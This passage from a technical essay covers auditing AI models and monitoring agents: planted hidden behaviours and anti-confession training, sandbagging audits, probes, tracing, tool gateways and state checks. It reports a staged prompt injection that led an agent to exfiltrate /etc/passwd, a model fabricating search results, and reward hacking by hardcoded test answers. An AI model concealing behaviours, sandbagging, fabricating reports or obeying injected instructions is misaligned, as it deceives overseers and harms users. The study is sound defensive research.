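In a real audit, nobody tells the auditor what to look for. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are fairly harmless, such as flattering every user. Others would worry anyone who deployed the model, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or planting loopholes in the code that scores another model's training.

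They trained each behaviour into the model using either 3,000 sample conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by showing them examples of good evasions or by a harsher method that also penalised confessions. The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. There were 16 runs for each combination of model and tool, or more than 11,000 audits in total.

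| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate, all models | What the tool requires |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.5% | Nothing more |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% | Many test conversations |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% | Writing the start of the reply |
| User's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% | Having the model write the user's turn |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% | Sending raw text without chat formatting |
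| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | Changing activations |

The helper model, which writes many varied prompts for a tool and collects the answers, made a large difference. Without it, prefilling and the other two sampling tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator barely used them. The investigator never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

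Tools that use internals helped under some conditions. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the harsher training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Honesty steering did the most damage, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the investigator pursued false leads. On models that had learned from sample conversations and had the harsher training, no tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

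Internals can help an investigator decide what to test. Some of the models, for example, were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific legislation. On one of these models, the investigator noticed this in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with sparse-autoencoder features, because features related to AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. This is roughly what Casper and colleagues would predict, since the features narrowed down which part of the enormous input space to test. But prefilling and text completion with the helper model each found the behaviour in 15 runs.

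In another case, a model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic. None of the internals-based tools helped the investigator find this. When the investigator had the model write users' messages, the invented users claimed to be from Anthropic. From this, the investigator identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it.

Part of the problem was how the investigator used the evidence. In models that cheated at impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, one active feature represented the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Despite this good clue, the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent might have followed it up, and agents have improved a great deal since Haiku 4.5. The ranking of the tools could well change with a stronger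 agent, so the benchmark is better evidence of what a modest investigator can do than of how much information the activations contain.

### What "black-box" leaves out

Most API customers can't use the winning tools, even though these tools don't require access to the model's internals. One is prefilling, which recent Claude models reject. The other two require the auditor to send an unfinished user message or a page of text with no roles, and a chat API that accepts only complete messages allows neither. Cywiński and colleagues count writing part of the user's turn as black-box, but describe it as a "non-standard" form of access.

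A customer testing a current flagship model is therefore close to AuditBench's ordinary-chat condition, where the success rate was 35.5%. By this measure, the customer loses more from the API's fixed message format than from the missing activations. The customer can still have a helper model write many varied ordinary prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test exactly that. Petri, the closest method they tried, did slightly worse than the investigator alone. Its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, so it often tested for the wrong behavior.

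Fine-tuning is another kind of access that can matter more than reading activations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on tests than it could. In their game, run largely by the UK AI Security Institute, one team trained five models, some of which sandbagged, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. Studying transcripts and varying the prompts failed. Linear probes for deception did better but also flagged models that were not sandbagging, and at the end of the first phase the auditors judged only one of the five models correctly.

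In the second phase, the auditors could train the models. Training on a single correct worked answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every model that had been holding back. It sometimes improved the other models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. A customer might be content to restore a model's performance without knowing whether it had been holding back, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't support fine-tuning.

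### Are planted behaviours easier to find?

All these audits involve behaviour that researchers put there on purpose. Critics of such tests say that this makes it unusually easy to find, and for tools that use internals they have good evidence. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 models that other training runs had given a narrow speciality, such as false facts about baking or a fondness for cats. They ran each model and its original on the same 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and computed

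average difference = mean of (activation after training − activation before)

at each of the first five tokens. Although the text had nothing to do with cakes or cats, the difference did. When the researchers translated it into tokens, words from the training topic came up, and when they added it to the model's activations, the model wrote about the topic unprompted. An agent with this information and five questions identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat managed 39% with fifty questions.

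The traces seem to be a kind of overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed them, and ordinary chat training, which covers many topics, left few or none. Cywiński and colleagues had the same problem in an earlier draft of their study, where reading the internals of the secret-word model worked unrealistically well until they mixed in unrelated conversations.

This makes the AuditBench results look worse for internals, since the tools did poorly on models that may have been unusually easy to read. But none of those tools compared a model with an earlier version of itself, the method that worked so well for Minder and colleagues. An API customer can't make that comparison, though the owner of a proprietary model can. The AuditBench models were also trained to resist adversarial prompts and prefills, which made them harder to audit from outside than a model that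 had merely acquired a bad behaviour. Planted behaviour can also be hard to spot. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors without internals never detected a narrow hidden loyalty unless they already knew whom it served.

A better answer to the objection is to audit for something that researchers did not plant. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses Chinese open-weight models, whose developers train them to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly anyway, so they contain the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 questions, collected more than 1,500 facts that a truthful model could mention, and tried to get two Qwen3 models to mention them.

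Simple methods worked well. One of the most reliable was to put 16 truthful answers to unrelated questions in the prompt before asking the sensitive one. Sending text without chat formatting also worked. Both methods also made three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, considerably more honest. Fine-tuning the smaller Qwen3 model on general examples of honesty raised the share of facts it revealed over ten attempts from 26% to 73%. Sparse autoencoders gave no clear benefit. Having the model write the user's turn, which had worked very well on planted secrets, made the answers less honest.

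Casademunt and colleagues also tested ways of catching false answers. The best method was to show the model its own answer as if another model had written it, and ask whether it was accurate. This was nearly as accurate as having an uncensored model do the same job. Linear probes did about as well on the smaller Qwen3 model and worse on the larger one, though they take less compute to run. An API customer can use the self-check and fill the prompt with truthful examples.

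This is encouraging, but the auditors knew the forbidden subjects and the correct answers from the start, which gave them a large advantage. Their results show that outsiders can get a lot of information out of a model once they know what to ask, but Casper and colleagues are mainly worried about the questions nobody thinks to ask.

Model owners are in the best position to find natural cases, and they report some of them in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Casademunt and colleagues cite one from Anthropic's November 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5. An early version of the model fabricated a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify. Anyone with a log of the search tool's output could show that the report was false. Showing that the model *knew* the user couldn't check takes evidence from its reasoning or its activations,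 and for a closed model only the owner has both. The case shows why internals might be needed, but Casademunt and colleagues don't say which kind of evidence Anthropic relied on.

### Predicting an agent's tool calls

If activations show what an agent is about to do, a monitor could step in before it acts. Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tested this at Barclays on two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. They cut off recorded agent conversations from an Nvidia dataset just before the agent's next step. They then averaged the model's activations over the last 32 tokens at several layers, converted them into sparse-autoencoder features, and trained two linear probes on the features. One predicted whether the next step required a tool, and the other whether the tool would be low, medium or high risk.

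The first probe was right 75.3% of the time on GPT-OSS and 71.4% on Gemma, where always giving the more common answer would score about 51%. The second was right 90.3% and 88.5% of the time, a much smaller improvement over its baseline. Most tools in the dataset only look things up, so a monitor that always answered "low risk" would score 88.8% and 86.7%. The share of high-risk steps caught is a fairer measure, and the second probe caught 49 out of 69 on GPT-OSS and 61 out of 89 on Gemma.

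Probes on the raw activations did better, predicting the need for a tool with about 81% to 82% accuracy, and risk with 94.0% on GPT-OSS and 96.3% on Gemma. Tatsat and Shater still prefer the sparse features, because a bank's auditors can see which features caused a warning. On Gemma, the features that mattered most for risk concerned passwords and logins, as one would expect. On GPT-OSS, they included one labelled "motivation / overcoming challenges", which would be hard to explain to an auditor. Removing the top ten features changed 4 of 10 predictions about tool need on GPT-OSS. This shows what the probe relied on but, as the researchers note, not what caused the model to call a tool.

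The most useful result is that the probe flagged in advance about three quarters of the tool calls that GPT-OSS missed. When GPT-OSS replayed the conversations, it failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that required one. On the test set, however, the probe raised a false alarm on 23% of the steps that needed no tool. It caught missed calls at almost the same rate as it recognised tool-requiring steps in general (74%), which suggests that it was mainly detecting whether a step required a tool. An API customer could train a classifier on the text of the conversation that might detect this too, but Tatsat and Shater don't compare the probe with one.

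The risk probe also transferred badly. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark the probes hadn't been trained on, its rating matched the expected one less than half the time for both models. In one trading example, it rated all five steps as high risk, including a request for account information. The probe for tool need did better, at 87.7% on GPT-OSS and 77.7% on Gemma.

The customer's harness can hold a requested tool call until a person or a rule approves it. Tatsat and Shater understate this ability when they contrast their monitor with logs, which record a mistake only after the agent has made it. The risk labels in their study came from keywords that sorted the tools into three tiers, so a harness could assign the same tiers by looking up the requested tool's name, with no probe and no errors. Missed calls are harder for the customer to handle, because the harness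 receives no request to hold.

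## The view that operators should watch actions and their effects

A company that builds an agent on another firm's model has to answer for what the agent does, whether or not it can see inside the model. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, rejecting the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot wrote. This was a small claim about words rather than actions, and other courts don't have to follow it, but a company whose agent paid out the wrong sum would be unlikely to have a better defence.

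A company that uses a proprietary model through an API can keep thorough records of what its agent does without explaining how the model works. The main argument for this approach is that a model can cause harm only through its outputs. A plan to delete a database does nothing until a program runs the command, and that program usually belongs to the company. An agent's words can also do harm, for example by giving a user bad advice, but the company already has that text.

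The records also stay useful when the model changes. A probe trained on one model's activations needs retraining for the next, and a team that moves to a competitor's model can't take the encrypted reasoning along. A log of refunds keeps the same columns whichever model is in use. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *AgentSight* that agent frameworks change constantly, while the operating system and network through which every agent has to act change slowly.

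They also point out that actions are hard to interpret on their own. A monitor that tracks only file operations can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing malware. So the records also need to include what people asked for and what the model wrote.

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. An employee approves a refund of $60 on a $200 order, and the agent calls the refund tool. The payment service moves the money, but its reply gets lost, and after 30 seconds the harness reports a timeout to the model. The model calls the tool again. This time the reply arrives, and the agent writes "refunded $60". The message looks right, but the shop has paid the customer an extra $60.

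### Traces and spans

The trace of a run consists of spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to the model, and has a name, a start and end time, a status and a set of named values called attributes. It also has its own ID, the trace's ID and, unless it is the first span, the ID of its parent, the span it belongs under. Software can use these IDs to arrange thousands of spans into a tree.

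OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring data, has been writing conventions for generative AI. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* gives each model call one span, whose name combines the operation and the model. The span covers a request that the model answers with text or by asking for a tool. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds spans for creating an agent, invoking it, running a workflow and executing a tool. Axiom, a monitoring company, says agent spans should include attributes such as agent and conversation identifiers when they are available.

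In this format, the refund run might look like this:

| Span | Time | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| invoke_agent refund-agent | 0–38 s | Agent ID and conversation ID; parent of the five spans below |
| chat gpt-6-astra | 0–3 s | Token counts; request for refund_order, $60, call ID "call_1" |
| execute_tool refund_order | 3–33 s | "call_1"; error: timeout |
| chat gpt-6-astra | 33–35 s | Token counts; request for refund_order, $60, call ID "call_2" |
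| execute_tool refund_order | 35–36 s | "call_2"; success |
| chat gpt-6-astra | 36–38 s | Token counts; final message, "refunded $60" |

The trace shows two refund calls, more than the agent's message mentioned, but it doesn't show how much money left the account. The first call timed out, which means only that no reply came back in time, so it may have refunded $60 or nothing. In a run with hundreds of spans, someone also has to notice the repeated call.

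The conventions are still changing. According to the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.38 added tool definitions and call details, 1.39 added support for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to outside tools, 1.40 added counts of cached tokens, and 1.41 added counts of reasoning tokens. The project also stopped recording every message as a separate event, because long conversations produced so many events that they were hard to search.

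According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, OpenTelemetry moved its GenAI conventions to a separate repository in June. As of 21 August, it still labelled them "Development" and had made no official release from that repository.

This at least slightly weakens the claim that such records outlast the model. Version 1.37 replaced the attribute "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", so a dashboard that filters on the old name would show no data after an upgrade. OpenTelemetry also tells software that follows version 1.36 or earlier not to switch by default, so two libraries in one agent can use different names for the same quantity. A team can protect itself by storing the version number with each trace and translating the names into its own fixed set. The underlying facts, such as which tool ran and with what arguments, don't depend on the names.

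### A gateway for tool calls

To find out what a tool call did, the team has to connect it to a change in another system. The first step is easy. OpenAI explains that when a model requests one of the customer's functions through the company's hosted agent service, the request includes a call ID, and the customer's code must return the result with the same ID. This ID links the model's request to the function that ran and the result the model received.

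The payment service's records are harder to connect to the harness's. The service gives each refund its own transaction number and normally returns it in the reply, but the reply to the first call never arrived. The harness therefore has no transaction number for that call, and the refund in the ledger seems unconnected to any call. The harness can fix this by sending an identifier with each request, in a reference field that the payment service stores beside the ledger entry. One entry is then marked "call_1" and the other "call_2", so each can be matched to its call.

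A tool gateway is a convenient place to do this. It is a program that every call from the harness to the tools must pass through. It can check whether this agent may use this tool, whether the arguments make sense and whether the amount is under a limit. It can also hold a call until a person approves it. The gateway should write its log entry before it forwards the call, and add the result afterwards. If it logged only finished calls and crashed during those 30 seconds, the shop's own systems would have no record of the first refund.

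A gateway can also prevent the second refund. Many payment services accept an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to a request. If two requests arrive with the same key, the service carries out only the first and returns its result for the second. *The Idempotency Key Your Agent Forgot to Send* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, argues that the model shouldn't manage these keys because it can't determine whether the lost attempt succeeded. The ordinary code around the tool handles every call and behaves the same way each time. The post also suggests sorting tools by their effects. An agent can repeat a database search freely, but any tool that charges or refunds a customer needs a key.

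The ID of the employee's approval is a better key than the call ID or the order number and amount, since one approval should lead to one refund, however many times the model attempts it. A key based on the call ID would not stop the duplicate, because the model's second attempt is a new call with a new ID. A key based on the order number and amount would stop it, but would also block a legitimate refund for another $60 item in the same order.

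OpenAI asks customers to follow the same logic when they send messages to its hosted agents. Customers should reuse the old key when they retry after a timeout, and use a new key for each new message, even if its text is identical to an earlier one.

Adding that key lets the operator fix the problem without learning anything about the model. The second call returns the result of the first, so the shop loses only $60 and the agent's message is true.

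### State checks

The trace left open whether the first refund had gone through. A state check answers this by comparing the ledger before and after the run:

unexpected change = (state after − state before) − expected change

Suppose the shop's account held $5,000 before the run and $4,880 after it, a change of −$120. The employee approved a refund of $60, so the expected change is −$60. The unexpected change is the remaining −$60, which is the duplicate refund. The expected figure has to come from the approval, because a figure from the agent's own report would be only as accurate as the agent.

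τ-bench, a benchmark that the company Sierra published in 2024, grades agents in a similar way. Agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline, and the benchmark compares the database at the end of the conversation with the state it should be in. Many different conversations can lead to the right bookings and refunds, and this kind of grading accepts all of them.

Sierra's researchers had two advantages that an operator lacks. They knew the correct final state of every task, and only the conversation changed the database. In a real shop, other people buy and return things during those 38 seconds, so the total balance would change anyway. The check has to cover a narrower part of the ledger, such as the entries for this order. An operator can also give the agent its own database account, so that the database identifies every change the agent makes, including changes missing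 from the trace.

For many tasks nobody can write down the correct final state in advance. Operators can then fall back on rules that must always hold, which programmers call invariants. The shop might use these two:

total refunded on an order ≤ total paid for it

total refunded under an approval ≤ amount approved

The refund run passes the order rule, because $120 is less than the $200 the customer paid. It breaks the approval rule, because $120 is more than $60. A shop with only the order rule would have missed the mistake, since that rule catches only refunds larger than the customer's payment. Databases can enforce some of these rules by rejecting any entry that breaks them. But somebody has to think of each rule first, so Casper and colleagues' worry about output tests, that nobody will ask the right question, also applies to invariants.

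Checks are also hard to time. Payment services often book a refund some time after accepting it, so a check that runs too early shows one refund instead of two. Waiting longer gives the agent more time to repeat the mistake with other customers.

Comparing two snapshots misses some harm. An agent can send a copy of the customer database elsewhere without changing the original, or delete a file and restore it before the second snapshot. The check also covers only the systems that somebody thought to include, and the shop can't take a snapshot of a stranger's inbox after the agent has emailed the wrong person.

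### Recording the whole machine

Many agents can run shell commands, and the gateway can log much less of what those commands do. It can log that the agent ran a script called build.sh, but not the other programs the script may start or download. Zheng and colleagues built AgentSight to record what those programs do.

AgentSight uses eBPF, which lets small programs run safely inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Some of these programs attach to the functions that encryption libraries such as OpenSSL use to send and receive data, and copy the agent's messages before encryption and the model's replies after decryption. Others detect new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight monitors only the agent's process and every process descended from it.

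The recorder then matches each action to a reply from the model by checking whether the process descends from the agent, whether the action follows the reply within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds, and whether a filename, web address or command from the reply reappears in the action. A second language model reads the combined record and judges whether the actions fit the task. Close timing and matching text make a link likely, but they don't establish cause and effect, although Zheng and colleagues say the method does. A script that waits a minute before acting, for example, would fall outside the window.

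Intercepting the traffic doesn't reveal the model's hidden reasoning either, because the recorder finds the same encrypted string that the harness does.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much AgentSight slowed down Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three jobs:

| Job | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Reported overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
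| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The claim of "less than 3%" is based on the average of the three percentages, 2.9%. Each percentage comes from three runs with the recorder and three without, and Zheng and colleagues don't report how much the runs varied. The highest, for writing code, comes from a difference of 1.1 seconds, and a model's response time can easily vary by that much. The slowdown looks small, but the exact number is too uncertain to plan around. It also covers only running time, not the price of using the second language model.

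In one test of AgentSight, an agent was told to download and build a C program. The project's README linked to a web page with hidden instructions, which the agent followed. It read /etc/passwd, the file that lists a machine's user accounts, and sent it to an outside server with a command that looked like part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model reported a probable attack with high confidence. A state check on the machine's files could have missed this, because reading a file and sending a copy elsewhere doesn't change it.

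This was a single attack that the researchers staged themselves. They don't report how often AgentSight raises an alarm over harmless builds, many of which also download files and run odd-looking commands. Their other cases are about efficiency. In one, an agent kept repeating a search with the wrong arguments, which an ordinary trace would also show. In another, six coding agents working on the same project delayed each other by locking files, which is hard to see in any single agent's trace.

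According to the AgentSight paper, the boundaries where the tool records activity are tamper-proof. But an agent that gained administrator rights on the machine could presumably switch the recorder off, so the operator should send the records to another machine straight away.

System-level recording adds little for the refund agent. It would record two connections from the harness to the payment service, about half a minute apart, but the kernel can't record what happens on the payment company's computers. This kind of recording is worth the effort mainly for agents that write and run code.

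### What the records leave unexplained

The shop can see from the final message that the agent reported a single refund. The trace shows two tool calls with a timeout between them, and the ledger shows that both moved money, though under the approval rule the second shouldn't have. The shop can't tell from these records why the model called the tool again.

The most obvious explanation is that the model assumed the timeout meant the call had failed. It may also have followed a line in the system prompt about retrying failed calls, or picked up the habit in training, on coding tasks where running a command twice does no harm. All three would produce the same trace. A reasoning summary might mention one of them, but the shop couldn't check it against the raw reasoning.

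The shop can still experiment by changing the error message to "outcome unknown, check the ledger before trying again", repeating the scenario a few dozen times and counting the duplicate refunds. If the number fell sharply, the wording mattered. That result would help the shop write error messages, but it wouldn't identify what in the model responded to the wording.

Someone who favours watching actions would say that the shop doesn't need to know why the model issues duplicate refunds, because the right idempotency key prevents them whatever the cause and will still do so after the next upgrade. That argument is convincing for this fault, but less so for tools that nobody has protected yet. If the model treats every timeout as a failure, it may also order stock twice or send a customer the same letter twice, and the shop will discover each problem separately. An explanation of the behaviour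 would cover all these cases, and it might let the model's owner train the model to stop.

### Retention and privacy

A complete trace can also expose private information because it contains whatever the agent read. For a refund agent, that means customers' names, addresses, complaints and purchases. Some software therefore leaves this out unless the customer asks for it. Docker's documentation, for example, describes a setting, off by default, that adds the text of prompts and responses to its agent software's traces.

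If the refund trace left out the tools' arguments, it would still show two calls to the same tool, but the shop couldn't tell whether the refunds were for the same person. A reasonable compromise is to keep tool names, IDs, amounts and error codes in plain form, and to replace names and addresses with a keyed hash, a scrambled code that is always the same for the same input. The shop can then see that both calls concerned the same customer without storing the customer's name or address in the trace. It can store the full text separately, let fewer people read it, and delete it sooner. It should keep the IDs and amounts longer, since a customer may dispute a payment months later.

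The model's owner may also keep a copy of the logs, even after the operator deletes its own. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. OpenAI was testing a system that it says can find patterns of misuse across related interactions without retaining customers' data. OpenAI lets approved organisations choose zero data retention for the whole organisation or for individual projects, although not every service supports it.

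### When the owner runs the harness

In the setups described so far, the customer runs the harness, which every tool call passes through. Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (April 2026) noted that the development kits model companies offer often limit how much of the harness customers can see. OpenAI's Agents API goes further, because OpenAI runs the harness itself. According to OpenAI's *Architecture*, this harness is a hosted copy of Codex, the company's coding agent. The customer's application sends tasks and receives events and results.

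How much the customer can record independently depends on where each tool runs:

| Part of the run | Where it happens | What the customer can record |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's own functions | Customer's code | Every call and result, through its own gateway |
| Tools on a remote MCP server | The harness calls the server directly | OpenAI's copy of the arguments, output and errors; an independent log only if the customer runs the server or controls the connection |
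| Commands in an OpenAI-hosted sandbox | OpenAI's computers | OpenAI's copy of the command, directory, exit code and output |
| Commands in a self-hosted sandbox | Customer's computers | The same, plus processes, files and network traffic |
| Calls to the model | OpenAI's computers | OpenAI's record of the responses |

If the refund tool is one of the shop's own functions, the shop's code still receives both calls and can still attach the right key. If the tool is on the payment company's MCP server, the harness calls it without going through the shop. The shop can read both calls afterwards, and its ledger still falls by $120, but it has no gateway of its own where it could stop the second refund.

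Customers can get some of that control back. OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference for the service, describes a list of the MCP tools that an agent may call, so the shop could leave the refund tool off the list and offer its own function instead. Another setting starts MCP server connections from the agent's environment instead of OpenAI's service. If the shop hosts that environment, it could route those connections through a gateway. Since 30 October, OpenAI has also offered eligible projects an automatic reviewer, a model that approves or denies some tool requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk. The reviewer works somewhat like a gateway, but OpenAI runs it and the customer pays for its tokens.

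A self-hosted sandbox restores only part of the system-level record. The customer can watch every process and file on its own machine. But the harness calls the model from OpenAI's servers, so a recorder like AgentSight could not capture prompts or replies from the machine's traffic. To connect an action with the model's request, the customer would have to match the action to a command in OpenAI's records.

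Those records are fairly good. OpenAI's *Observability and usage* says that a customer can follow a live stream of events, list saved messages and tool calls, inspect individual turns, and export a session's trace as OTLP JSON, a format that OpenTelemetry software can read. The saved record of a command includes its text, working directory, exit code and duration, along with its output if available. The customer can also trace a command to its turn and, through the turn, to the subagent (a helper started by the main agent) that ran it. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes a comparable service for the company's own hosted agents. Such an export may well be more thorough than anything a small team would build itself.

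The gaps are in the details:

- OpenAI doesn't indicate whether it has cut a command's output short, so a customer who sees ten lines can't be sure that there were only ten.
- Token counts may be missing or change later, and OpenAI warns that they aren't a final bill.
- When one agent gives a task to another, the text may be encrypted, in which case the customer knows that the main agent delegated something but not what.
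- The event stream doesn't replay what a customer misses during a dropped connection. OpenAI says that the saved items allow customers to recover completed work, but not every intermediate event.

OpenAI also warns that a turn can count as completed even if one of its tools failed. The refund run would count as completed under that definition, so a customer who monitored only turn status would see no problem.

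Privacy is harder to manage as well. OpenAI's *Agents API* states that the service doesn't support zero data retention and can restrict storage to a particular region only in the United States. Running the sandbox on the customer's own computers doesn't change either limit. Customers can delete a session, but they should export its trace first if they might need to investigate it later.

An operator who relies on the exported trace is relying on the model owner's account of what happened. If the shop and OpenAI disagree about whether the model, the harness or the shop's own function caused a loss, the shop's ledger and function logs are the only evidence that doesn't come from OpenAI. That is a good reason to keep tools that move money in the shop's own code.

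Another problem in long runs is compaction, in which the harness periodically replaces older parts of the conversation with something shorter because a model can take in only so much text at once. The Agents API does this itself, and since 30 October has done so in the background by default. Its reference lists the kinds of output an agent can produce, from messages to shell commands, and compaction isn't among them.

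OpenAI's ordinary API for model calls, where the customer can run the harness, also offers compaction. This leaves the user's messages unchanged and replaces the model's earlier messages, tool calls, tool results and reasoning with one encrypted item, according to OpenAI documentation that a user quoted in *Compact a Response with Previous Response ID*, a thread on the company's developer forum. OpenAI calls this item opaque and says it isn't meant to be human-interpretable.

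A customer with its own harness still has the original conversation in its logs, but after a compaction it can no longer see what the model is working from. If the refund agent then refunded the same order a third time, the shop could prove that the agent had received the results of both earlier calls, but it couldn't check whether the encrypted item still included them.

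## The view that an open-weight model can stand in for a closed one

If the shop ran its refund agent on an open-weight model, on its own computers, it could probe and patch the very model that sent the second refund, though the switch may not be worth the cost. It could also leave the agent on GPT-6 Astra and study an open-weight model instead. This costs much less, but it helps only if findings about that model also hold for GPT-6 Astra.

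### Running the agent on an open-weight model

A team that hosts its own model has white-box access to it, including activations and a logprob for every token in the vocabulary, with reasoning on or off. According to OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, the company's open-weight models also return their full reasoning to whoever runs them, for analysis and safety research, while its hosted models do not. OpenAI advises operators to show end users a summary instead of this text, which may contain harmful content or reveal the operator's instructions. An operator who follows this advice withholds the raw reasoning from its users, much as OpenAI does from its customers, but can still read it when something goes wrong.

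An open-weight model also stays the same until the team running it changes it. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) put the same true-or-false questions to eleven models, then repeated the test five times about two months later. The models they ran on their own hardware reproduced the earlier results exactly. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they reached through an API, gave identical results in all five repeats, but these had a correlation of only 0.925 with the earlier results. The model behind the API had changed in the meantime, and a customer's tests of a hosted model can go out of date in this way without warning.

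The main drawback of using an open-weight model instead is lower capability. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

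The four-month estimate is for the strongest open models, and a team that wants activations may have to settle for a smaller one. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in Epoch's table, against 158.2 for GPT-5.5. The smaller gpt-oss-120b, which runs on a single GPU, scores 140.8, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones and concludes that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though its data are imperfect.

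Open-weight models may lag further behind closed ones on the long, multi-step tasks that agents perform. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models on hacking tasks. The better one, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also used a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, finishing level with Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2.

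AISI treats the long exercise as weaker evidence because it has fewer exercises of that kind, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or the ability to sustain a plan. It also warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities. Its overall estimate of the lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured through most of 2025. That improvement may not have lasted, since the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The Decoder reports that in a joint British and American government test, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin.

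None of this may matter for an agent that reads an approval and calls one refund tool, but it probably does for a coding agent that works unattended for hours, and better monitoring may not make up for it. A probe like Tatsat and Shater's can warn of missed tool calls, but a stronger model might miss fewer.

Hosting is the next expense. Epoch lists one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at 235 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone take up 470 GB, enough to fill six 80 GB GPUs, though compressing them reduces this. Chlenski and colleagues work at Meta, which makes the Llama models, but they were short of computing capacity and called the 70-billion-weight versions of Llama through an API, so they had no activations for those models.

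A team that wants a model's activations has to rent or buy GPUs and pay for them even when the agent is idle. API prices therefore make open-weight models look cheaper than they are for this purpose. AISI put a 100-million-token run of its network attack at about $85 on either Claude model, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro, but those figures use the developers' own API prices, which cover text output but not access to activations.

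It also needs people who can collect labelled examples, train probes and notice when they stop working, as Google's probes did on long prompts. And it loses the filters that a model's owner runs around a hosted model, so whoever deploys the open model has to guard against misuse without the owner's help. AISI met hardly any refusals from the open models it tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when asked again.

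### Experiments on other people's hardware

A team that wants to try these methods before paying for GPUs can run them remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) describes two tools for this. With nnsight, which the *VASAE* experiments used to extract activations, a researcher writes ordinary code for steps such as "save the vector at layer 14" or "replace it with this one". nnsight can turn that code into a graph of operations and send it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large open models loaded on shared GPUs. NDIF carries out the operations while the model runs and returns the results.

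This is close to the research API that Casper and colleagues proposed for auditors of closed models, except that here the weights are already public. No commercial text API allows the third run of the Eiffel Tower experiment, but it would be a routine request here. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, Northeastern University developed the service with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, and access is free for research. That makes it useful for studying an open model, but a shop couldn't run its live refunds through it.

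### One number that both kinds of model return

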